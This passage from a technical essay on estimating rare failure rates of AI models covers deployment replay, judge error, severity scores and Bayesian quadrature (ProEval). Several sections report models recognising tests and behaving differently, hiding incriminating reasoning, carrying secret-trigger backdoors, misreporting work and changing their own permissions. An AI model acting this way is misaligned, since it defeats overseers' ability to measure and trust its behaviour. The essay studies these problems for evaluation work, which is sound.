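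OpenAI's floor of one in 200,000 messages is roughly what the sample sizes imply. In 200,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate turns up once on average and has a 37% chance of not turning up at all. OpenAI sets a higher threshold, about one in 35,000, for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, assuming that the automated audit will notice any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because the audit has been tried on only one real case, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

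The failure probability being estimated can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. Even so, a failure probability for "ChatGPT traffic" should include the date of the traffic it describes.

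Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent's tools act on files and services that have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4-based discriminator shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, once the simulator was given the original record, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

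OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but the number of tasks limits its value as evidence about catastrophes. Even if none of 54,000 tasks had been flagged, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a flag would be about one in 18,000 per task.

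### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer models and compared the flagged rates with those in production.

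The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. In the main paper's comparison on three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data. The WildChat forecasts were better than one might expect from old data in which two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in deployment, although no model in the original conversations had done this.

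Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the estimates from WildChat were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting completed work, as for the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories. Most of those categories are the same six, so the two figures can't be plain averages of the same errors. A few very large errors may account for the 37. Either way, public chat data seems a poor basis for estimating how often an agent will do something catastrophic.

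Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled, because the judge needs the reasoning to tell whether the model was unsure.

### When the model recognises the test

So far we have assumed that $f(x)$, the chance that the model fails on input $x$, is the same in a test and in use. A model that can distinguish the two may behave differently in each, and then the $f(x)$ that the evaluator measures is not the one that applies to users.

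In an extreme case, a model recognises a test with probability $\rho$ and never fails when it does, but otherwise fails with probability $p$. The measured failure rate is then $(1-\rho)p$. If $\rho = 0.99$, the estimate is 100 times too low, and running more tests makes it more precise without correcting the error. The statistical limits on clean runs don't correct it either, because they apply only to the measured failure rate.

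Williams and colleagues checked how recognisable their tests were by giving full records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real traffic or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For ordinary test sets, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

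A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted. In 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its chain of thought that its alignment was being evaluated. In the tests, this reasoning was also more likely to affect the model's behaviour.

These results are good evidence for using replay instead of handwritten scenarios, at least for common misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence for an estimate of $10^{-5}$ or below, because averages that match over hundreds of thousands of chats may not match on the few inputs where a catastrophe is possible. A model may recognise a simulation far more easily when it has a chance to steal money or disable a monitor than when a user asks for a recipe.

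Measuring test recognition through a model's written reasoning is also getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, figures like this are lower bounds.

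### How a small judge error swamps a rare failure

Suppose the inputs are right and the model behaves normally. The count of failures still depends on the judge, which can make two kinds of mistake. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and $\varepsilon$ its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged rate $q$ is then

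$$q = s\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

Take $p = 10^{-5}$, a judge that catches every failure ($s=1$), and $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, so that the judge is right about 99.9% of harmless outputs. In a million runs there are about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. The flagged rate is $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$, about 100 times too high. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + \varepsilon(1-p)} = \frac{10}{1{,}010} \approx 1\%,$$

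a calculation that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, recommends at the base rate expected in deployment. The flagged rate is also nearly the same for every $p$ below $10^{-5}$, so a tenfold improvement in the model would hardly show.

Real detectors can be much less accurate than this judge. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined one that ranked a random hijacked run above a random clean one 87.9% of the time, a standard measure of accuracy. With the threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, one alert in 13 was true when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only one alert in 250 would be true.

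The false-alarm rate depends on the inputs too. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of this detector's alerts were correct when all the clean runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. An evaluator who measures $\varepsilon$ on easy examples will therefore underestimate it for a test set full of borderline requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on challenging prompts about hate, it scored 0.868, compared with 0.943 for an earlier model. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which don't break the company's rules.

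False alarms could also make the forecasts from deployment simulation look more accurate than they are. The graders flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies for extremism, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would produce about that many flags with no real failures. The same graders scored the simulated and the real replies, so their false alarms would appear in both. The median error of 1.5 therefore shows how well the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. Williams and colleagues say their graders have been validated but may be imperfect.

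### Correcting the rate or checking the flags

If $s$ and $\varepsilon$ are known, the equation for $q$ can be solved for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \varepsilon}{s-\varepsilon}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for ordinary benchmarks, with $s$ and $\varepsilon$ estimated from a set of outputs that people have labelled. When failures are rare, the estimator subtracts two almost equal numbers. Suppose we estimate $\varepsilon$ from 10,000 harmless outputs. About 10 will be false alarms, give or take three, so the standard error of $\varepsilon$ is about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 30 times the $p$ we want to measure. The corrected estimate will often be negative. Reducing that error to half of $p$ would take about 40 million labelled outputs.

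*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, but at $p = 10^{-5}$ even an excellent judge isn't good enough. The paper also notes that one labelled set can be used for several models only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. A new model that writes about dangerous subjects in more detail, but not enough to count as a failure, could raise $\varepsilon$ enough to look much more dangerous.

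A second, more careful check of each flagged output works better. In the example, a person would review about 1,010 outputs instead of a million. At 20 dollars a review (another invented price), this would cost about 20,000 dollars instead of 20 million. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, only the 10 real failures remain, and the estimate has a relative error of about 32%, all due to chance.

The reviewer has to be very accurate on the cases that the first judge wrongly flagged. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of these false alarms, that adds 10 false failures to the 10 real ones, and the estimate is twice the true value. At 10%, the estimate is 11 times the true value. Two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes, so a second automated check could confirm far more false alarms than its average accuracy suggests. The model also still has to be run a million times.

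Nor can it recover failures that the first judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated judges of customer-transaction agents and found that one caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one deployment, this judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative when the judge misses so much. That is a little too strong if the sensitivity is known, because the limit for clean tests can be adjusted. With $n$ runs and no flags, the 95% upper limit becomes

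$$p_u \approx \frac{3}{s\,n},$$

so 1,000 unflagged runs with $s = 0.2$ give a limit of 0.015 instead of 0.003. The real difficulty is knowing $s$ for a failure that has never occurred. Evaluators can plant artificial failures and see how many the judge catches, but a planted failure may be more obvious than one the model tries to hide.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs is a more direct test, though a weak one. If 3,000 reviews turn up no failure, missed failures could still make up one in 1,000 of the unflagged outputs, which is 100 times $p$. Content platforms have the same problem when they measure how often users see prohibited material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a quickly computed risk score to choose which items get careful labels, then reweights the results so that the choice doesn't bias the estimate.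 The score is never used as a label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests dividing the outputs into groups and reviewing fewer from those where the automated judge agrees well with people. This saves the most reviewing when that agreement differs greatly between groups.

### What a severity score adds

A yes-or-no judge records 1,000 tests without a failure as 1,000 zeros. A severity score $S$, with failure defined as $S \ge \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$, also records how close each output came to failing. One model's highest score might be a fifth of the threshold, while several of another model's outputs score just below it. The yes-or-no judge gives both models the same results, and so the same 3-in-1,000 upper limit on the failure rate, but most people would worry more about the second model.

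We can calculate the gain if we assume a distribution for the scores. Suppose they are normally distributed and the threshold lies 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, so $p = 10^{-5}$. If we estimate the mean and standard deviation from 1,000 runs and calculate $p$ from them, the relative error is about 45%. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 runs to reach the same error.

That gain depends entirely on the assumed shape. A logistic distribution has a similar bell shape to a normal distribution but thicker tails. If the scores follow a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the true $p$ is $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$. An evaluator who assumed a normal distribution would report a value 44 times too low and still state the same 45% error. Methods that work through increasing levels of severity avoid assuming a shape for the whole distribution, but they still need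 scores that rise as behaviour gets closer to failure.

Some behaviours have a natural scale. Eshra and colleagues count the tokens in a reply, and a reply of 9,000 tokens is closer to a limit of 10,000 than one of 500 is. Money moved without permission and files deleted can be measured in much the same way. For most harms, someone has to invent a scale, and people may not agree on how to use it. Annotators for *PreAct-Bench* rated agents' behaviour from 0 to 5, and their agreement was 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The ratings were therefore noisy, but agreement on a simple yes or no was about the same, so using the finer scale lost little agreement.

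The score also has to measure progress towards the failure in question. A refusal that explains in detail why a request is dangerous may score higher than a curt one without being any closer to compliance. If the evaluator has an example of a milder or more common version of the failure, they can check whether high-scoring inputs fail more often after rewording than low-scoring ones. If they don't, the score will direct the search towards the wrong inputs.

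Some failures may have no near misses. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase would reply normally to everything else, including phrases that differ by one word. A model that hides its intentions until supervision has lapsed could score as safer than an honest one, because the honest model reports its doubts and mistakes. In such cases, scoring how close each of a thousand replies came to failure gives no more information than recording that none of them failed.

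## Bayesian quadrature

Bayesian quadrature uses the positions of the inputs as well as the test results. Direct sampling ignores the positions and gives every test the same weight, so if an evaluator tests three prompts and the third is nearly a copy of the second, that part of the input space counts twice. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) breaks Bayesian quadrature into four steps: putting a prior on the function $f$, evaluating $f$ at some inputs, calculating the posterior for $f$, and using that posterior to estimate the integral.

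The complaint about repeated points appears in Rasmussen and Ghahramani's *Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2002), which credits it to a 1987 paper by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, "Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound". O'Hagan worked out an alternative in *Bayes-Hermite Quadrature* (1991), for inputs that follow a normal distribution. The mathematics is older. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, a survey of the field, trace it to work by Suldin in 1959 and Larkin in the 1970s, and credit O'Hagan and Persi Diaconis with making the method popular. (The complaint has less force for a language model that answers at random, since a second run of the same prompt can still add information about $f(x)$.)

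### Gaussian processes and kernels

The usual prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The evaluator specifies it by choosing a mean function $m(x)$, the value expected at $x$ before any tests, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. If the covariance is high, a surprising result at $x$ changes the prediction at $x'$ a lot.

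When inputs are lists of numbers, such as embeddings, a common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance at each input and $\ell$ is the length scale. The values of $f$ at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 if the inputs are one length scale apart, and 0.01 if they are three apart. Suppose a severity score has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and one test gives a score of 2. At an input one length scale away, the prediction rises to 1.2 and the variance falls to 0.63. Three length scales away, the prediction is 0.02 and the variance is almost unchanged. Choosing a length scale therefore means assuming how similar an input must be to a tested one for the test result to help predict its score. This kernel also assumes that $f$ is very smooth. The Matérn kernels, another common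 family, allow rougher functions.

### From the function to its integral

Write the integral as $I = \int \pi(x) f(x)\,dx$, which equals $p$ when $f(x)$ is the chance of failure. An integral is a weighted sum carried to its limit, and a weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal. So before any tests $I$ has a normal distribution, with mean and variance

$$\mu_0 = \int \pi(x)\,m(x)\,dx, \qquad V_0 = \iint \pi(x)\,\pi(x')\,k(x,x')\,dx\,dx'.$$

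The covariance between $I$ and the value at a tested input $x_i$ is

$$z_i = \int \pi(x)\,k(x,x_i)\,dx .$$

The remaining step is a standard fact about normal variables. If two of them are jointly normal, then learning the second shifts the mean of the first by the covariance divided by the second's variance, times the surprise. It also lowers the variance of the first by the squared covariance divided by the second's variance. After one test at $x_1$ with result $y_1$, this gives

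$$\mathbb{E}[I \mid y_1] = \mu_0 + \frac{z_1}{k(x_1,x_1)}\big(y_1 - m(x_1)\big), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[I \mid y_1] = V_0 - \frac{z_1^2}{k(x_1,x_1)} .$$

With $n$ tests, let $K$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of tested inputs, and let $z$, $y$ and $m$ be the lists of the $z_i$, the results and their prior means. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[I \mid y] = \mu_0 + z^{\top}K^{-1}(y-m), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[I \mid y] = V_0 - z^{\top}K^{-1}z .$$

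If the results contain random noise with variance $s^2$, the evaluator adds $s^2$ to each diagonal entry of $K$.

The entries of $K^{-1}z$ are the tests' weights. Two nearly identical prompts share roughly the weight that one would have had alone, which addresses O'Hagan's complaint. Mahsereci and Karvonen note that some weights can be negative. This is odd for an evaluator, because a failure on an input with a negative weight would lower the estimate of $p$.

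The formulas replace one hard integral with two others, $z_i$ and $V_0$. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) quotes O'Hagan's description of the danger as "degenerating into infinite regress". The usual remedy is to pick a kernel and an input distribution for which both integrals have exact formulas. Nobody has such a formula for the distribution of user prompts, but an evaluator can average the kernel over a large pool of prompts instead. This takes little compute because evaluating the kernel doesn't require running the model on the pool.

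### One test worked by hand

Take inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a prior mean of zero, the kernel $k(x,x') = \min(x,x')$, and a single test without noise. This kernel describes Brownian motion, a path that starts at zero and wanders at random. The prior variance of the integral is

$$V_0 = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \min(x,x')\,dx\,dx' = \frac{1}{3}.$$

For a test at $t$, the covariance with the integral is

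$$z(t) = \int_0^t x\,dx + \int_t^1 t\,dx = t - \frac{t^2}{2},$$

and the variance of the test result is $k(t,t) = t$. Putting these into the formulas for one test gives

$$\mathbb{E}[I \mid y] = \left(1-\frac{t}{2}\right)y, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[I \mid y] = \frac13 - t\left(1-\frac{t}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A test at $t=1$ gives the estimate $y/2$ and leaves a variance of $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$. The best test maximises the amount subtracted from $1/3$. The derivative of that amount is $(1-t/2)(1-3t/2)$, which is zero at $t = 2/3$. A test there gives the estimate $\tfrac23 y$ and leaves a variance of $1/3 - 8/27 = 1/27$, less than half of what the test at $t=1$ leaves.

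The two thirds comes from the shape of the posterior mean, which rises in a straight line from zero to $y$ at $t=2/3$ and then stays flat. It stays flat because under this kernel the expected change after the last test is zero. The triangle under the rising part and the rectangle under the flat part each have area $y/3$, so the estimate is $2y/3$. When the last test is at 1 there is no rectangle, and Mahsereci and Karvonen show that the trapezoidal rule then gives the same estimate.

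The best test location and the remaining variance do not depend on the test result $y$. For example, a test at 2/3 leaves a variance of 1/27 whether it returns 0 or 50. This independence holds for any fixed kernel and any number of tests, so an evaluator can choose every test before running the first.

With this kernel, the best $n$ tests leave a variance of $1/\big(3(2n+1)^2\big)$, while direct sampling has an average squared error of $1/(6n)$ for functions drawn from the same prior. Ten optimally placed tests are therefore as good as about 220 random ones. The advantage grows with $n$ because the root-mean-square error shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with optimal placement, but only as $1/\sqrt n$ with random sampling.

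Noise removes much of this gain. If the test result has a noise variance of 1, equal to the prior variance of the function at $x=1$, the best single test leaves a variance of about 0.20 instead of 0.037. Most tests of language models are noisy, since one run on a prompt shows only whether the model failed that time. Mahsereci and Karvonen found only one substantial analysis of Bayesian quadrature with noisy results.

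### Where the error bar comes from

The variance formula doesn't use the test results, so the stated uncertainty is only as reliable as the kernel. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the width of the interval even if the test results stay the same. *Conditional Bayesian Quadrature* (2024) warns that the posterior variance means little unless the evaluator chooses the prior carefully.

Evaluators usually choose the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood, taking the values under which the observed results were most probable. The error bar then depends on the results. In the one-test example, suppose the kernel is $\sigma^2\min(x,x')$ with $\sigma^2$ unknown. After a test at 2/3, the maximum-likelihood value is $\sigma^2 = 1.5\,y^2$ and the remaining standard deviation is about $0.24\,y$, so a larger result gives a wider interval. If $y=0$, the fitted $\sigma^2$ and the stated uncertainty are both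 zero. An evaluator who fits the scale this way with a prior mean of zero therefore gets an interval of zero width after 1,000 clean tests, just as with the usual error bars.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani ran into a milder version of the problem. On a smooth function of one variable, their method easily beat direct sampling once it had more than about ten samples. It even beat the best possible importance sampler, which nobody can build without already knowing the answer. With very few samples, however, it sometimes did very badly. When the sampled values happened to be similar, the fitted length scale was too long, and the method gave a wrong answer with a tiny variance. This stopped happening at around 16 samples for their function. If a function is zero almost everywhere, it will take far more samples before the values differ.

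They also tried the method on a seven-dimensional integral, where it generally did better than direct sampling and a more elaborate sampling scheme. However, its estimate of the integral was occasionally negative, even though the integrand could never be. They attributed this to the prior, under which the function can take negative values and is expected to vary by similar amounts everywhere. The real function was high and uneven in some regions and low and flat in others, and a model's failure rate probably has a similar shape.

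### Choosing the next test

The variance formula also ranks tests before anyone runs them. Let $k_t$ be the posterior kernel after $t$ tests, and let $z_t(x) = \int \pi(x')\,k_t(x,x')\,dx'$. Testing $x$ next lowers the variance of the integral by

$$\frac{z_t(x)^2}{k_t(x,x)+s^2},$$

and active selection picks the input for which this is largest. The numerator is large when $x$ has a lot in common with untested inputs that make up much of the input distribution. Another natural rule is to pick the test expected to give the most information about the integral, in bits. Mahsereci and Karvonen show that for the standard method both rules choose the same inputs.

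Choosing tests one at a time isn't quite optimal. In the worked example, this puts the first test at 2/3 and the second at 1/3, which leaves a variance of 1/54. An evaluator who planned both tests together would put them at 2/5 and 4/5, reducing the variance to 1/75. The stepwise rule is still the usual one because it is much easier to compute. When tests differ in price, the evaluator can divide the gain from each by its cost, which matters if one agent task costs $5 and another $500.

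For rare failures, this rule can choose the wrong tests. In the coding-agent example, one task in 10,000 let the agent change its own permissions. Suppose the kernel has the same prior variance for every task, and results on permissions tasks are unrelated to results on the rest. The permissions tasks then contribute to the variance of $p$ in proportion to the square of their share, or $10^{-8}$, so the rule will almost never select one. If the evaluator estimates the integrated risk $R$ instead, and a permissions failure does a thousand times as much harm, the share of $10^{-4}$ becomes a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01. The evaluator therefore has to include the harm term in the integral before choosing the tests. Even then, the kernel should allow for a higher failure rate on permissions tasks, which a squared exponential kernel with one fixed $\sigma^2$ doesn't do.

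With a fixed kernel, finding a failure also doesn't lead to more tests near it. Results affect the choice of later tests only if the evaluator refits the kernel along the way or, as *Automated Model Selection with Bayesian Quadrature* (2019) explains, puts the Gaussian process on something other than $f$ itself.

### ProEval and its priors

The most developed use of Bayesian quadrature on language models is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. *ProEval* estimates a model's average score on a benchmark from a few of the questions, scoring each 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. Its main idea is to learn the mean function and the kernel from earlier evaluations, so that the surrogate can predict fairly well from the start which questions are hard.

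If other models have already answered the same questions, their scores supply the prior directly. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of source model $i$ on question $j$, with $N$ source models in all. The prior mean for question $j$ is the average of the $y_{ij}$, and the kernel between questions $j$ and $j'$ is the sample covariance

$$\hat k(j,j') = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_{ij}-\bar y_j\big)\big(y_{ij'}-\bar y_{j'}\big).$$

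If three of 15 models failed a question, the target model starts with a predicted failure rate of 0.2 on that question. If the same three models failed a second question, the target's failure on one raises its predicted failure rate on the other. ProEval builds this prior only from models that make similar mistakes to the target's on other benchmarks, and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three such models.

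A new benchmark has no earlier scores, so the kernel has to come from prompt embeddings. It is a Matérn kernel, applied to the embeddings either as they are or after training a small network to make them better predictors of past scores. With the untrained embeddings, the prior mean on a new benchmark is 0.5 for every question, which is reasonable for a hard exam but 50,000 times too high for a failure with a probability of $10^{-5}$.

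Testing then follows the variance-reduction rule, whose choices don't depend on the target's answers, so a whole batch can run in parallel. The surrogate can also search for failures by picking questions that it predicts the target will fail and where its prediction is still uncertain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions picked this way, compared with 17% of random ones. Like a red team's success rate, the 48% measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the model fails in ordinary use.

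### What the unbiasedness theorem covers

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is "unbiased and bounded". The proof assumes that the target and all source models are independent draws from one Gaussian process, that every source model answered the same questions, and that $N$ is much larger than the number of tests $t$. Under those assumptions, the estimate calculated with the learned prior equals, on average, the estimate calculated with the true prior from the same results.

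This guarantee is narrower than the unbiasedness of direct sampling, where the estimate averages out to the model's true failure rate however its failures are distributed. Even an evaluator who knew the true prior could be badly wrong about a particular model, and Huang and colleagues' estimator would make the same error. In particular, a prior built from other models would miss a model with one unusual and dangerous behaviour.

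The experiments don't meet the third assumption. They involve 16 models, so there are at most 15 sources, and the main results use between 7 and 20 tests. The bound has $N-t-2$ in a denominator, which must be positive. With 15 sources, that is true on only one of the nine benchmarks, SVAMP, where $t=7$. There, if some question splits the source models about evenly, the bound on the gap between the two estimates is more than 300 at 95% confidence, although the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. The evidence for ProEval is therefore its measured accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be loose and needs far more source models to be useful. They suggest that a developer could use the many checkpoints saved during training as sources.

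### ProEval's measured savings

The nine benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, law and safety. In the safety benchmarks, the models judge other people's text or generated images, and they fail when they disagree with human raters. The table compares the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after testing about 1% of each benchmark with a prior from other models' scores.

| Benchmark | Tests | Direct sampling | ProEval |
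|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 16 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 20 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 15 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 15 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 15 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| DICES (safety of chat replies) | 15 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (safety of images) | 15 | 10.8 | 0.2 |

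These results are impressive for so few tests, but the method did worse than direct sampling on some benchmarks when the target differed from the source models or when the prior came from prompt embeddings alone. Much of the gain comes from the prior. With the same prior and randomly chosen questions, the error was already lower than with direct sampling on all nine benchmarks. Active selection reduced the error further on seven of them, for example from 4.8 points to 0.6 on the law questions.

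ProEval reports needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true rate. Some runs got there after one or two questions, which means that the average of similar models was nearly right before the target model was tested. The comparison also counts tests only until the error first falls to one percentage point or less, and the estimate can move away again afterwards. This may have happened on three of the four benchmarks used for the comparison, where the error after 13 to 20 tests was between 1.3 and 1.6 points. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate is close enough to stop testing.

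### Why the savings don't carry over to rare failures

An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is useful when a model fails 10% of the time, but not when $p = 10^{-5}$. In that case, an evaluator who ran no tests and reported zero would be off by only 0.001 points. One who reported 0.9% would also be within one point, even though that is 900 times the true value. Estimating $p$ to within 10% requires an absolute error of at most $10^{-6}$, which is 10,000 times smaller than the one-point error in ProEval's headline result.

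The benchmarks' failure rates are also far above this range. On SVAMP, several quite different methods had an error of exactly 4.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because they all estimated zero and the true failure rate was 4.1%. Even that rate, one of the lowest in the study, is about 4,000 times $10^{-5}$.

When failure rates are low, small errors in the surrogate distort the estimate as much as a judge's false alarms do. If the surrogate overestimates the chance of failure by 0.001 on every input, the estimate at $p = 10^{-5}$ is about 100 times too high. Huang and colleagues say that quadrature can give an accurate average even when predictions for individual questions are uncertain. This works on a benchmark where hundreds of questions contribute to the average and their errors partly cancel. For rare failures, a handful of inputs may supply the whole integral, so nothing offsets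 an error on them.

A Gaussian process also assigns probability to impossible values. If the posterior for $p$ has a mean of $10^{-5}$ and a standard deviation of 0.003, almost half of the distribution is below zero. Truncating the distribution at zero doesn't fix the estimate, because it raises the mean to about 0.0024, or 240 times the original mean.

ProEval's prior from other models' scores has another defect when a failure is new. If no source model ever failed on any prompt, every prior mean and every entry in the kernel is zero. The update formula then multiplies each result by zero, so the estimate would stay at zero even if the target failed all 15 of its tests. Adding a kernel based on prompt embeddings would fix this, but there would be no past failures from which to learn its variance. Huang and colleagues defend strong priors by arguing that learning from scratch takes too many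 expensive tests. That is fair for benchmarks on which many models have failed in similar ways, but for a catastrophe that has never occurred, the past scores contain nothing to learn from except perhaps milder versions of the same behaviour.

Bayesian quadrature has other limits that are not specific to ProEval. If every input has the same small chance of failure, it doesn't matter which inputs are tested, and no kernel can make a thousand runs without a failure more informative than they are under direct sampling. If failures instead fill a small region, a kernel can help only if results outside the region help predict results inside it. Covering the space more densely soon becomes impossible, because a grid with just two values in each of 16 dimensions has 65,536 points, and embeddings usually have many more dimensions. *A Bayes-Sard Cubature Method* describes estimates in high dimensions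 as "acutely sensitive to the prior".

The pool of prompts also has to be large. If one prompt in 100,000 fails, a pool of 1,500 has about a 1.5% chance of containing a failing prompt, while a pool of a million would contain about ten. Computing a million embeddings is feasible, but the surrogate would then have to identify those ten prompts from a thousand tests that probably included none of them.

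Engineers have had more success using the Gaussian process to model a continuous measure of severity and calculating how often that measure crosses the failure threshold. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses a Gaussian process model of an expensive simulation to calculate a range that probably contains the simulation's failure probability. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010) derives rules for choosing tests that reduce uncertainty about such a probability. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), methods of this kind have shown "spectacular" savings, typically at failure probabilities of $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-3}$.

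### Keeping the estimate between zero and one

Several variants of Bayesian quadrature rule out impossible values. The simplest one in *ProEval* rounds each question's predicted failure rate to 0 or 1 before averaging. This sometimes helps on ordinary benchmarks, but it is useless for rare failures because it rounds even a predicted failure rate of 0.4 to 0. With priors from prompt embeddings, the rounded estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash had errors of 4.1 points on SVAMP and 4.2 on GSM8K, probably because every question's predicted failure rate was rounded to 0.

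Huang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which passes the Gaussian process through a curve that turns any number into a probability. This suits yes-or-no results better, but the posterior of the integral is no longer normal and has no exact formula, so they had to approximate it. After testing 1% of the questions, the classifier was off by 16.5 points on StrategyQA, more than twice the error of direct sampling, and by 5.2 points on SVAMP. If the true rate on SVAMP is 4.1%, reporting zero would have been more accurate. They say that classifiers need more work before anyone can draw firm conclusions, and two results from one approximation are weak evidence against the whole approach.

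*Sampling for Inference in Probabilistic Models with Fast Bayesian Quadrature* (2014) models the square root of the function, so that $f = \alpha + g^2$ for a Gaussian process $g$ and a small constant $\alpha$. If $g(x)$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, then $f(x)$ has variance $4\mu^2 v + 2v^2$. Uncertainty is therefore greater where the function is high, and a rule that tests the most uncertain inputs will concentrate on regions where failures have already appeared. This is an improvement for an evaluator who has seen some failures. A common approximation replaces the square with its tangent at $\mu$, which drops the $2v^2$ term and gives zero variance wherever $\mu = 0$, even after very little testing. An evaluator who has seen no failures therefore needs to be careful when using it.

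The other option is to model the logarithm of $f$, with $f = e^{g}$, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani suggested for integrands that can't be negative. This scale suits failure rates that differ by powers of ten. But the goal is still to estimate the average of $f$, which depends heavily on the spread of $g$. If $g$ has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the mean of $f$ is 14 times its median, and if the standard deviation is two factors of ten, the mean is about 40,000 times the median. The estimate then depends mostly on the upper tail of the prior, where there are no data.

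A single yes-or-no result can't go into this model directly, because a test without a failure would be entered as zero, which has no logarithm. The evaluator needs a measured failure chance for each tested prompt, such as the estimates that Angell and colleagues obtained by sampling from an altered model. The Phi-4 rewrites suggest that these chances can differ by more than a factor of 100,000 even among paraphrases. With a kernel that allows for this much variation, tests on one prompt provide little information about another.

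## Structural reliability and learned failure boundaries

A surrogate has very little to learn from if the chance of failure is almost zero everywhere. Structural engineers instead model a safety margin, which varies from input to input even when nothing breaks. They call this margin a limit-state function, $g(x)$. It is positive where the structure holds and zero or negative where it fails. The inputs with $g(x)=0$ form the limit state, the boundary between safety and failure. For a beam, $g$ could be strength minus load. For a language model with a severity score $S$ and a failure threshold $\tau$, the equivalent would be $\tau - S$.

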